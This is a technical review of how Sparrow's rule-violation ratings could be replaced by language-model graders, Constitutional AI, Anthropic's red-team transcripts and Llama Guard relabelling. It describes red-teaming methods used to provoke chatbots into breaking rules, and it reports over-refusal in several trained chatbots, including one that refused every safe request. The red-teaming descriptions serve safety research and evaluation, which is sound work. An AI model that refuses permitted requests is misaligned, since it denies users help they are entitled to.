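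For reinforcement learning, the team adds the scores instead of multiplying them. An answer's reward is its preference score plus the average of its rule scores, both put on a common scale, minus a small penalty for length and a large one for bad formatting. The average weights every rule equally, so the rule against sexual aggression, with 284 ratings, counts as much as the feelings rule, with 4,302. Errors in scoring the rules with few ratings directly affect the reward.

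DeepMind also used the adversarial dialogues in reinforcement learning, where Sparrow has to continue existing conversations. Some of these conversations were raters' dialogues, both ordinary and adversarial, cut off at a random point. Others came from a public set of questions, a language model prompted to write provocative questions, and Sparrow talking to itself. A substitute dataset with good labels for bland conversations would therefore replace the raters' labels but give the model little practice at handling hostile users.

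### Specific rules or one general rule

DeepMind tested whether asking raters about rules separately was worthwhile, in one of the few experiments that changed the raters' instructions while keeping the chatbot the same. The team collected 1,078 dialogues with the prompted, untrained model. Raters each tried to make it break one specific rule in 538 dialogues, and the general rule "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful" in the other 540. The instructions for the general rule listed the specific harm rules as examples, much as LaMDA's had done. New raters then judged the dialogues against every rule. Two people judged each rule, and no one judged more than five rules for the same dialogue.

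Raters assigned a specific rule were more likely to get Sparrow to break it than raters who were free to look for any harm. The gap was particularly large for the rule against financial advice. The general group's list of examples included that rule, but they seem to have rarely thought of trying it.

Someone asked to make a chatbot say something harmful will probably think of insults, racism or violence. A friendly tip about where to invest savings doesn't feel like harm, and a rater who does think of it may expect something cruder to work better. Assigning raters a rule to break removes that choice and spreads their effort evenly across the rules, whereas in open-ended probing most of the effort can go to a few popular topics. Collecting more open-ended dialogues would mostly add to those topics, so even a much larger dataset could have very little on financial advice.

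Open-ended probing exposed harms that no specific rule covered in at least 19 of the general group's dialogues. (The paper gives the size of this group as 566 here and 540 elsewhere.) Five involved advice on killing or poisoning people, and three gave advice on suicide. In another, the model claimed that climbers don't need breathing apparatus on Everest. The team found these by looking for dialogues that raters had called harmful without agreeing on a specific violation, which one author then read. The method is rough, since its results include a case of racially motivated slander, which the rule against identity attacks ought to cover.

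The second comparison was of how much raters agreed. For each dialogue, the team merged the verdicts on all the specific harm rules into a single verdict on whether the model broke any of them. Alpha was 0.53 for the merged verdict (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general harm rule (0.29 to 0.46). Glaese and colleagues conclude that people agree more when asked about specific harms.

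The difference looks real, but specific wording may not be the whole reason for it. Several of the harm rules are about Sparrow posing as human. Two raters can easily agree that a chatbot claimed to have a favourite food and still disagree about whether that harmed anyone, so some of the gain may come from asking about things that are easier to see. There are also at least eleven specific harm rules, and no rater judged more than five per dialogue, so each merged verdict must combine answers from at least three people, while a general verdict is one person's opinion. When the team calculated alpha for each rule separately, the general rule ranked in the middle, which means raters agreed less about some specific rules than about harm in general.

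The third comparison was between two classifiers built on Chinchilla. One received the text of each rule and estimated the chance that the dialogue broke it, and the team used the highest estimate as the classifier's score. The other was trained only on whether a dialogue was safe or unsafe overall. The team measured both by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random dialogue with a violation higher than a random one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

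| Training data | Classifier with rule texts | General safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half of it | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier that used rule texts did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. This is a strong argument for asking raters about one rule at a time if a team wants to expose fewer of them to unpleasant material.

Both classifiers learned from the same answers to the same rule-specific questions, which the team merged into a single safe-or-unsafe label for the general classifier. Neither used the verdicts on the general harm rule, so the comparison isn't evidence about what raters should be told. The gain comes from keeping the answers separate and giving the model the text of each rule. The two classifiers also differed in design, since one produced a yes or no in words and the other had a new output layer to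 train from scratch, which is a handicap with so few examples. The comparison used only the 538 dialogues from the specific-rule group, about 380 for training and 160 for testing, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

An outside group has a practical reason to prefer separate verdicts for each rule, since they are easy to merge later. If a public dataset records only that a dialogue was harmful, nobody can tell which rule the model broke without rating the dialogue again.

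### What the training changed

In the final tests, raters got Sparrow to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of dialogues. DeepMind says the original prompted model broke rules roughly three times as often. The 8% figure covers 18 of the 23 rules, excluding the four helpfulness rules and the general one. It is based on those raters' own judgments, leaving out any marked "unsure". On ordinary factual questions, raters found Sparrow's answers plausible and supported by the quoted evidence 78% of the time.

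Training helped with some rules but not with those on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues offer three possible reasons, including that they had collected less data on these rules out of concern for the raters.

The paper's own counts don't support this explanation very well. The rules on medical and legal advice have over a thousand ratings each. The rule on conspiracy theories has 734, and the rules on threats, identity attacks and sexual aggression have between 284 and 547, yet none of these is on the list of failures. If the amount of data were the main problem, the rules with fewer ratings should have been among the worst.

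They also say that Sparrow often finds web pages that support a bad answer, and this reason fits the advice rules better. When one user asked how to sue someone over a slap, Sparrow found a legal website and explained how to claim for emotional distress. The preference raters might well have liked that answer, since it was relevant and came with a source.

The third reason, and the most interesting for label substitution, is that many of the people who chose between replies had never done the probing or rule-rating task, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it. Both groups met the same nationality, language and education requirements. If this explanation is right, differences in what DeepMind had told them were enough to make one set of labels work against the other.

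A comparison of training methods, run without search or reranking, is consistent with this. When the team trained only on the preference reward, raters liked the new model's replies much more than the prompted model's, but the violation rate rose. Adding either adversarial conversations or the rule reward to the training lowered the rate. Using both gave the lowest rate, and raters still clearly preferred the result to the prompted model. But no run used preference raters who had first learned the rules, so it remains possible that people who know the rules would choose the same replies because they find a direct answer about their legal position more useful than a suggestion to see a lawyer.

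This comparison also means that the rule labels are only part of what lowers Sparrow's violation rate. Hostile conversations lowered it even when the reward came from preferences alone. If researchers rebuilding Sparrow replaced the labels and also dropped the hostile conversations, their model could still break the rules often, and they might wrongly blame the new labels.

The training had a side effect that no rule label could have caught. DeepMind tested Sparrow on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions are deliberately ambiguous: the text doesn't contain enough information, and the right answer is "I don't know". The bias score for these questions is

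bias = (share of questions answered with a guess) × (2 × share of guesses that fit the stereotype − 1)

A model scores 0 if it always declines to guess or if half its guesses fit the stereotype. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, and scores rose in 10 of the 11 categories.

Most of the rise in the bias score seems to come from the model guessing more often. Its accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell from 87% to 65% after training, so the share of wrong answers nearly tripled, from 13% to 35%. The guesses themselves were, if anything, slightly less stereotyped. Dividing the bias scores by the shares of wrong answers suggests that, roughly, 69% of guesses fitted the stereotype before training and 64% afterwards.

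The preference labels are a plausible cause, since people comparing replies tend to prefer one that answers the question, though DeepMind didn't isolate the reason. A rater looking at a single dialogue would have had trouble spotting the problem, because one wrong guess about who in a story was bad at maths looks like a simple mistake. It takes hundreds of answers to see a pattern in the mistakes. The test conditions were also somewhat artificial, because the model declined every BBQ question when given only its usual prompt, and the team had to add five worked examples to get it to guess.

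### Where Sparrow's raters disagreed

In the main preference test, raters chose the best of three replies. Excluding ties, two raters picked the same reply 67% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44, which Glaese and colleagues describe as fairly low. They cite earlier work in which labels with similar disagreement were still good enough to train on, because individual quirks tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

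Agreement was also low on the subtler rules, including the one on microaggressions. This may be partly because violations were rare, as only 10% of the ratings for that rule were breaks. But these rules are hard even for experts. Glaese and colleagues reproduce a discussion among themselves about a dialogue in which a user asks Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend. One author objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, and the first agreed. A third then noticed that Sparrow had said it was "clearly not a male", which could suggest that it had some other gender.

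They had time to discuss their answers and change their minds, unlike a paid rater judging alone. The Sparrow paper suggests that better instructions, more training or a structured debate might raise agreement on such rules. Until then, if a substitute label disagrees with one of DeepMind's on a subtle rule, that is weak evidence that the substitute is worse. On preferences, a new rater who chose the same reply as one of Sparrow's raters two times out of three would agree with them as often as they agreed with each other.

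## Language models in place of Sparrow's rule raters

DeepMind published the wording of Sparrow's 23 rules but apparently not the ratings, so an outside group that wants to train a chatbot on written rules needs another source of ratings. Several groups have used a language model to judge whether a reply complies with short rules, often ones they wrote themselves.

### From a written rule to a training signal

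A language model that follows instructions well (the grader) works like DeepMind's rule reward model, but without that model's training on human ratings. A program puts a dialogue and one rule into a fixed prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the grader answers yes or no to whether the dialogue breaks the rule.

The grader gives a probability as well as a yes-or-no verdict, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" has 0.18, the estimated chance that the reply follows the rule is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 0.8.

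A developer can use this estimate as a filter and discard any reply that scores below, say, 0.5. The developer can also use it to label which of two replies is preferred. Suppose a user asks about investing, and one reply recommends a particular fund and scores 0.1 on the rule against financial advice, while another explains what a fund is and scores 0.9. The program marks the second as preferred, and the developer can train a reward model on many such pairs. The developer can also skip the reward model and add the estimate to the reward during reinforcement learning.

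The layout of the prompt affects how much compute grading takes. Glaese and colleagues put the dialogue first and the rule last, so their model could process the dialogue once and reuse that work for every rule. A grader with separate instructions and examples for each rule can reuse little of that work, but the developer can improve the prompt for one rule without changing the others.

### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

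In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) contrast their method with Sparrow's, which needed more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. Their method, developed at OpenAI, used 518 human-labelled replies.

Their rules mostly cover how a chatbot should refuse. An example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and assigns each request one of three responses. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for users who talk about harming themselves, adds empathy and encouragement to seek help. The model should comply with everything else, including safe requests that look unsafe, such as classifying a hateful comment.

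The team broke this policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's morals. The propositions on threats, insults and claims to human feelings closely match Sparrow rules. Unlike a Sparrow rule, a proposition can count for or against a reply depending on the request. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but is a fault in a hard refusal.

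For each reply, the grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The reward is then

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the team had a model write four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that called for a hard refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with the forbidden content. A short computation then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, each better reply scored at least one point higher than each worse one. Sparrow's formula had no such step, so a good preference score could outweigh a near-certain violation.

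The researchers made the 518 human labels by marking which propositions were true of each reply. They then compared the grader's answers with these labels and rewrote its prompts by hand to fix the mistakes. They note that an improved prompt applies to all the data at once, whereas new instructions for human raters may mean throwing old ratings away.

Comparing 14,000 with 518 overstates the saving in human work. The 518 excludes the human rankings used to train the reward model that produced the helpfulness score. The work on Sparrow's dialogues also included people's attempts to provoke the model, while the OpenAI team used an automated moderation model to select its prompts.

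### The comparison with human feedback

Mu and colleagues trained three large chatbots on the same helpfulness data. One had no safety training, one learned from human safety ratings, and one was trained with the rule grader. The middle two columns show judgments by researchers on the team, who didn't know which chatbot had written each reply. The last column shows how Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, judged the chatbots' replies to 790 unsafe prompts from public chatbot logs.

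| Safety training | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Unsafe prompts: judged safe by Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Rule grader | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

The headline F1 score, which combines the two middle columns, is 97.1 for the chatbot trained with the rule grader and 91.7 for the one trained on human ratings. But the chatbot with no safety training also scores higher than the one trained on human ratings, at 95.8. F1 gives an unnecessary refusal the same weight as a harmful answer. On the unsafe prompts, the rule-grader chatbot gave an unsafe reply 4.8% of the time, four times the rate of the chatbot trained on human ratings. A developer who worried mainly about harmful answers could reasonably prefer the human ratings.

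The human-feedback chatbot refused so often partly because of how the team had collected its data. Annotators had to produce four replies of varied quality to each prompt and rate them from 1 to 7. The instructions didn't say how often the bad replies to a safe request should be refusals, and only a third of the safe requests had a refusal among their bad replies. Refusals in the reward model's training data were therefore mostly good replies, even if annotators rated every reply correctly. The first chatbot trained with this reward model refused every safe request in the evaluation. The team then added a stock refusal to the low-rated replies for each safe request and trained again. The table shows this corrected version, which still refused 15% of safe requests.

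The remaining gap could reflect other differences between the two methods as well as people judging worse than the grader. Annotators gave each reply one overall score, while the grader answered separate questions. The human scores were used to train a reward model, while the grader's scores went straight into reinforcement learning. People decided which requests to refuse in one case and an automated system decided in the other, and they disagreed on 15% of the requests that the system classified as safe.

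Two runs with a smaller chatbot narrow the possible explanations a little. Adding the rule reward to the human-trained reward model cut unnecessary refusals by 16 percentage points, so the human ratings led to far fewer such refusals once the rule reward penalised them directly. In the other run, the team set large weights by hand. The resulting chatbot was almost as safe as the one trained on human ratings, with 98.6% of replies free of disallowed content compared with 99.3%, but it refused only 12% of safe requests instead of 25%. (Two column headings in the appendix appear to be swapped, so these figures follow the paper's text.) The experiments lack a run in which people answer the same separate questions as the grader and their answers feed the reward in the same way.

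Mu and colleagues ran the experiment that best isolates the effect of the labels. They trained chatbots with graders of four sizes and kept the rest of the set-up the same. The chatbots were about equally safe, but those trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests. This pattern matches the graders' mistakes, which for the smallest grader were mainly on safe requests. With that grader, the reward ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons for safe requests, but in only 5% for requests that needed a hard refusal. With the largest grader, the figures were 1.5% and 0.3%.

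### Choosing the rules for each example

A longer list of rules covers more kinds of harm, but most of the rules will be irrelevant to any one dialogue. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to pick the useful rules for each pair of replies. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, then scored replies to about 5,000 real user prompts on every rule, using a scale from 0 to 1.

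For each pair of replies, the method picks the five rules with the highest values of

|score of reply A − score of reply B| + γ × relevance

Relevance measures how similar the rule's text is to the user's prompt, and γ sets how much relevance counts. Suppose two replies explain how to put out a kitchen fire, and one recommends throwing water on burning oil. The replies might score 0.9 and 0.2 on a rule about physical danger and 1.0 each on a rule about sexual harassment. The method would use the physical-danger rule and ignore the harassment rule.

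Scoring every pair on 100 rules would take a lot of compute, so the team trained a small model on 63,000 pairs to predict which five rules would be chosen. For new data, this model picks the rules, Llama scores both replies on them, and the reply with the higher average score is labeled preferred.

Li and colleagues also prove that the rules with the largest score differences carry the most information about the true preference. This result is useful only to the extent that the scores are accurate. If Llama gives one reply a badly wrong score on a rule, the error creates a large difference, which makes the method more likely to choose that rule.

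The team labelled only 1,000 pairs this way and used them to train an existing reward model further. Its score on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two replies, rose from 92.7 to 95.1. Choosing five rules at random gave 93.3, using all 100 gave 93.9, and having GPT-4 pick the better reply without any rules gave 93.4. The advantage over using all 100 rules is about 9 of the 740 test pairs.

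A further experiment comes much closer to replacing only the labels. Li and colleagues trained one reward model on the original human labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies, and another on labels from their method. The table shows how often each model scored the right reply higher after training on 5,000 pairs, averaged over two random samples.

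| RewardBench safety test | Pairs | Human labels | Rule-based model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a model should refuse | 136 | 72.8% | 90.1% |
| Dangerous requests | 100 | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Offensive requests | 100 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Unsafe requests that resemble safe ones | 154 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Safe requests that resemble unsafe ones | 250 | 94.0% | 89.6% |
| Overall | 740 | 91.2% | 93.7% |

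Li and colleagues conclude that their method can improve on human labels, but judging from the rows, it seems mostly to have made the reward model favour refusals. Refusing is the right choice in 490 of the 740 pairs, so favouring refusals raises the total score even though the score on safe requests falls by 4.4 points. Anthropic's raters also had different instructions from those used for RewardBench, and may have preferred a careful answer where the benchmark counts a refusal as correct.

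At OpenAI, replacing human ratings with a rule grader made the chatbot refuse less, but here model labels made the reward model favour refusals more. Much of the difference probably comes from the lists of rules. OpenAI's propositions included whether the reply fully answered a safe request, while a list of only safety rules gives a judge little basis for scoring a helpful answer higher.

### Sparrow's rules in Claude's constitution

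Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model on its own judgements, which are guided by written principles. In the first phase, the model criticises and rewrites its replies according to a principle. In the second phase, it compares two replies, and its choice serves as the preference label. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) lists the principles used for Claude, the company's chatbot, with eleven under the heading "Principles inspired by DeepMind's Sparrow Rules".

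The overlap between the two lists confirms that the eleven principles draw on Sparrow's rules. The principles cover 17 of the 23 rules, often in nearly the same words, and some combine two or three rules. They omit the four rules on helpfulness, the general harm rule and the rule against obviously false statements.

Claude's constitution changed the form of Sparrow's rules, though, from prohibitions to comparisons between replies. Sparrow's "Do not offer financial advice" became "Choose the response that least gives the impression of offering financial advice". If both replies recommend a stock, a Sparrow rater would mark two violations, but a model applying Claude's principle would still choose one of the replies. Some wording also became broader. Sparrow's rule against sexually aggressive statements became a principle to choose the reply that is "least threatening or aggressive".

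Claude's training also drew only one principle per comparison, whereas Sparrow's reward model scored each answer on every rule. The constitution has 58 principles. If each is equally likely to be drawn, the one on financial advice would be used in about one comparison in 58, and most of those comparisons will have nothing to do with money. Li and colleagues designed their selection method partly to avoid this problem.

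Anthropic found that much longer and more specific principles tended to make the method less effective. Mu and colleagues found that models judge more accurately when asked about one specific thing. The findings needn't conflict, since a long principle may combine many questions that OpenAI would have asked separately. Anthropic doesn't report what the Sparrow-derived principles contributed, so its reuse of them shows that it found the rules worth copying but gives little evidence of how well a model enforces them. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of standalone principles with a constitution that explains why the company wants the behaviour it describes.

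Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes an open version of the method. The team took about 42,600 prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and had Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model with few safeguards, answer each one, criticise its answer and revise it. They used half of the results as fine-tuning examples and half as preference pairs. The principles came from Anthropic's earlier example constitution. Those that Hugging Face prints are general, such as whether a reply is suitable for young children, and are not the ones derived from Sparrow's rules.

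The team marked every revision as better than the original without comparing the two, although it found that the model sometimes failed to detect a harmful answer. Training on some of these preference pairs must therefore have instilled a preference for one bad reply over another.

The trained model avoided undesirable content on all ten test prompts, compared with five for a baseline without the constitutional data. With a well-known jailbreak added to the prompts, the scores fell to five and one. A model fine-tuned only on the revisions got the same scores, so training on the preference pairs made no difference. Ten prompts are too few to conclude much more, and they came from the same dataset as the training data. General helpfulness rose slightly on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, perhaps because the examples came from a stronger model.

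### How often models and people agree about a rule

No known study compares an outside model's verdicts with Sparrow's own ratings, but several papers from 2026 compare models' judgements with people's on other written rules. *EUDAIMONIA* uses a rubric to check for undesirable chatbot behaviour. *Chain of Risk* scores models' reasoning and final answers on twenty safety principles, and *BabelSafe* tests safety rules in many languages. *PROBE* covers the policies of AI agents that use software tools. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* sorts replies by whether they, for example, refuse a request or offer safe help. The table includes Cohen's kappa where available, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

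| Study | Human check | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 6 people, 90 cases | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) |
| *Chain of Risk* | 3 people, 80 cases | 84.7% on reasoning, 86.7% on final answers |
| *BabelSafe* | 10 people per case | 81.6% overall, 72.6% on replies |
| *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* | 1 person, 105 cases | 68.6% (kappa 0.56) |
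| *PROBE* | 2 people, 207 cases | Near chance |

A model can't be expected to agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, two people agreed 88.9% of the time, barely more often than a person and the model did. In *Chain of Risk*, people gave reasoning exactly the same severity score as each other 80.9% of the time, slightly less often than the models matched people's scores. By this standard, replacing one rater with a model would have changed little.

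In *PROBE*, by contrast, the two annotators disagreed on only one of 208 cases, so the policies were clear enough to them. The model flagged 159 of the 207 cases on which they agreed, and its verdicts were barely related to theirs. Both annotators were among the paper's authors, which may have made their agreement unusually high, but disagreement among people still can't explain the model's failure.

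Agreement also depends heavily on which cases the researchers choose. *BabelSafe* deliberately uses replies close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, which lowers agreement. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a small OpenAI model applied a whole safety policy to more than 28,000 items from two public datasets and matched the human safe-or-unsafe labels 92% and 93% of the time. Judging an item against a whole policy should be harder than judging it against one rule, so those datasets probably contain many easy cases.

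Language models are not necessarily more consistent than people. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* tested one model with three versions of the judging prompt, and the model gave the same answer under all three for only 75.1% of replies. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that five language models often disagreed when labelling the same safety data.

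If a developer labels all the data with one model and one prompt, the labels don't vary with those choices, but any misreading of a rule recurs throughout the data. Human raters also make shared mistakes. Some of OpenAI's annotators favoured replies to suicidal users that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country. But with several raters, one of them may live elsewhere and notice the problem.

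### The rules that raters were spared

DeepMind collected few ratings on the more harmful rules because of the precautions it took for its raters. A model can rate any number of harmful dialogues without distress, which Anthropic gives as one reason for using model feedback.

A person or a model still has to write the text to be rated. Hugging Face reused prompts that people had written to provoke a chatbot. Mu and colleagues had a model without safety training write the forbidden replies. They used the same kind of model as the grader because it labelled disallowed content more precisely. A group that can only use a heavily safety-trained model may therefore get worse ratings on rules about such content.

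OpenAI's largest grader was 99.6% accurate on threats and 99.2% accurate on insults. The smallest was only 2.9% accurate on threats. A score that far below 50% on a yes-or-no question suggests that it almost always answered yes and that almost none of the replies contained a threat. If so, a grader that always answered no would score about 97%. The researchers also tuned the prompts on the same 518 replies they used to test the graders.

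These figures are therefore weak evidence of how many real threats the grader would catch. Measuring that would require a large set of replies that contain threats, each with a reliable human verdict.

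## Anthropic's red-team transcripts in place of rule-by-rule probing

A language model can judge whether a reply breaks a rule, but a group rebuilding Sparrow also needs conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot break rules. Anthropic released 38,961 such transcripts in August 2022, a month before DeepMind presented Sparrow. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset, which has nearly seven times as many dialogues as BAD. The attackers chose their own targets, though, and nobody asked them whether the chatbot had broken a particular rule.

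### The attackers and their instructions

Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 52% were women, 82% were white and about two-thirds had a college degree. We can infer little from the survey about who wrote most of the transcripts, because it was anonymous and roughly 50 people produced about 80% of the data. A classifier trained on the transcripts therefore learns mostly from what those 50 people tried.

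Anthropic instructed attackers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It gave them a few example topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At each turn the attacker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. These choices also gave Anthropic preference labels for training a reward model.

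Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They encouraged attackers to stay within their own tolerance for unpleasant material, so coverage of the most upsetting topics depended on who was willing to raise them. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused templates. As a result, many transcripts are near-duplicates, and the data is less varied than the total suggests.

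### Who judged whether an attack worked

At the end of each conversation, the attacker rated their own success from 0 to 4. The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and attackers reported success about 35% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with Sparrow's 8% violation rate, because Anthropic's attackers could try whatever seemed easiest, often against models with little safety training, while Sparrow's attackers had to get the model to break an assigned rule.

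Ganguli and colleagues also had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. Among the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the full scale. It rose to 0.49 when the team counted only whether a rating was at least 3, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker.

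The last increase suggests that attackers judge their own conversations a little differently from people reading them afterwards. The same could be true of Sparrow's probers. But the increase is small, and kappa doesn't show whether the attackers were stricter or more generous than the reviewers.

Anthropic's reviewers had no rules, yet they agreed with each other about as well as Sparrow's raters did on specific harm rules. But the two sets of dialogues came from different models and attackers, and blunt attacks may be easier to judge. DeepMind's comparison of specific and general rules is better evidence because it used the same dialogues for both.

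### Open-ended and rule-targeted data side by side

The table compares the two datasets. Its last row is an inference from how each team labelled its data, since no known study has trained the same classifier on both.

| | Anthropic's transcripts | Sparrow's probing data |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker is told | Get the assistant to say something harmful, on a topic of your choice | Get the model to break one stated rule |
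| Who judges success | The attacker, plus three reviewers for 1,000 transcripts | Normally the attacker |
| Model attacked | Four kinds of model, each in three sizes | Prompted Chinchilla, then successive trained versions |
| Harms covered | Whatever attackers thought of, with topic tags on a small sample | 23 rules, some with a few hundred ratings and one with 4,302 |
| What a classifier can learn | Whether a conversation went badly overall | Whether it broke a given rule |

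Anthropic's red-team transcripts record attacks on four kinds of model: a plain language model, one prompted with examples of good behaviour, one that used a reward model to choose among 16 drafts, and one trained with RLHF. The largest prompted model accounts for 17,739 transcripts, or 46% of the total, because Anthropic used attacks on it to train the reward model. Only 7,871 transcripts come from RLHF models.

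Models that chose among drafts were the hardest to attack, but Ganguli and colleagues note that they often stayed harmless by being evasive. A classifier trained on these conversations might learn to equate evasion with safety. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a researcher could, because each transcript records which model produced it.

The topic tags came from the review of 1,000 transcripts. Each reviewer could choose up to two of 20 tags, and the most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour and bullying. Self-harm, child abuse and animal abuse were less common. Reviewers often chose "Other", so the list must have left out a good deal of what attackers tried.

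A later analysis of the dataset, *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024), counts only 742 tagged transcripts, about 1.9% of the total (the paper gives 0.02%). A tag would have to apply to 38% of them to match even the 284 ratings for Sparrow's rule against sexual aggression.

Ganguli and colleagues found a group of 916 attacks that sought personal information, then removed from the public data every transcript that matched a pattern for addresses, phone numbers and similar details. The filter probably removed many of the conversations in which the model gave out something that looked like personal data and kept those in which it refused. The public data may therefore contain many privacy attacks but few that succeeded.

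### What the tags can supply for three of Sparrow's rules

A group that wanted to train Sparrow's rule model could try to turn the tags into rule-violation labels. It would get the following for three of the rules.

| Sparrow's rule | Nearest tag | What the tag can supply |
|---|---|---|
| No financial advice | None known | No labels |
| No claiming to have a body | None known | No labels |
| No microaggressions | Discrimination; hate speech | Conversations in which the attacker was after prejudice |

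None of the tags that Ganguli and colleagues name in their text is about money or the chatbot's claims about itself. Neither subject appears among the themes Anthropic marked on a map of the whole dataset, which include theft, piracy, cheating and harmful health information. This is consistent with DeepMind's own open-ended probing, where financial advice was also scarce.

A missing tag can't serve as a "follow" label either. In a conversation about shoplifting, the chatbot might mention that it once worked in a shop and hurt its back. A reviewer would tag the theft but have no reason to record the chatbot's claim to have a body. To get usable labels, someone would have to check the transcripts again against that specific rule.

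The tags for discrimination and hate speech are closer to the rule on microaggressions, but they describe what the attacker was trying to get. The success rating helps only partly. Suppose an attacker asks for a racist joke, and the chatbot declines but remarks that people from the targeted group are surprisingly articulate. The attacker might rate the attempt 0 because no joke appeared, while a Sparrow rater would probably mark a violation. Some attacks rated as failures may therefore contain subtle violations, although no one has counted them.

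### Meta's relabelling for Llama Guard

Meta built a safety classifier from Anthropic's data by keeping some of the text and replacing all the labels. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, took the attacker's opening message from each conversation and threw away the rest. One of Meta's own models wrote new replies, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's in-house red team then labelled every message and reply as safe or unsafe and assigned each unsafe one to a category. (The paper cites Ganguli and colleagues but calls the source preference data, so the messages may have come from Anthropic's paired replies, which the same task produced.)

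| Category | Opening messages | New replies |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7,228 | 6,550 |
| Criminal planning | 3,915 | 4,292 |
| Violence and hate | 1,750 | 1,909 |
| Drugs and other controlled substances | 566 | 581 |
| Sexual content | 283 | 347 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 166 | 222 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 89 | 96 |

More than half of the opening messages were safe under Meta's policy, even though people wrote them while trying to provoke a chatbot. Some attackers presumably began innocently and turned to the harmful part in later messages, which Meta discarded. Others may have wanted something the policy doesn't forbid, such as ordinary swearing.

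Relabelling can correct the labels on existing messages, but it can't add messages on topics that attackers seldom raised. Criminal planning makes up 58% of the unsafe messages and self-harm only 1.3%. A group that relabelled the same messages with Sparrow's rules would face similar gaps, and could find almost no messages about financial advice.

Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three-quarters of the data, and tested it on the rest. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that ranks every unsafe item above every safe one. Random scores would give about 0.5, roughly the share of unsafe items. Llama Guard reached 0.945 on messages and 0.953 on replies, compared with 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation tool.

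That comparison favours Llama Guard, because the same team labelled the training and test data under the same policy, while OpenAI's tool enforces a different one. Results on other groups' labels are more informative. On OpenAI's public moderation test, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's tool 0.856. On ToxicChat, a public set of real messages to chatbots, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's tool 0.588.

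About 10,500 relabelled conversation openers, each with a new reply, were evidently enough to train a competitive classifier. Inan and colleagues didn't train a version on Anthropic's original ratings, so it is unknown how much the new labels contributed to the classifier's performance. Meta's labels also sort harms into broad categories, so they wouldn't show whether a reply broke one of Sparrow's narrower rules.

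The scores for individual categories are hard to interpret. Llama Guard scored 0.943 on self-harm replies, among its best results, but only a quarter of the data was held out for testing, so the test set would have contained only about 24 unsafe replies on self-harm.

### STAR's detailed instructions and matched raters

DeepMind later gave attackers even more specific instructions than it had for Sparrow. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that fills in a template for each conversation. The template names the rule to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also names a demographic group to target. Attackers still choose their own topic. The 225 attackers, all in the United States, held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed company model in January 2024.

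Two other people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasoning. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third annotator read both explanations and gave another rating. Medical professionals and fact-checkers rated the conversations that tested rules in their fields. Annotation took 1,622 hours and the attacks took 1,614, so using separate judges roughly doubled the work.

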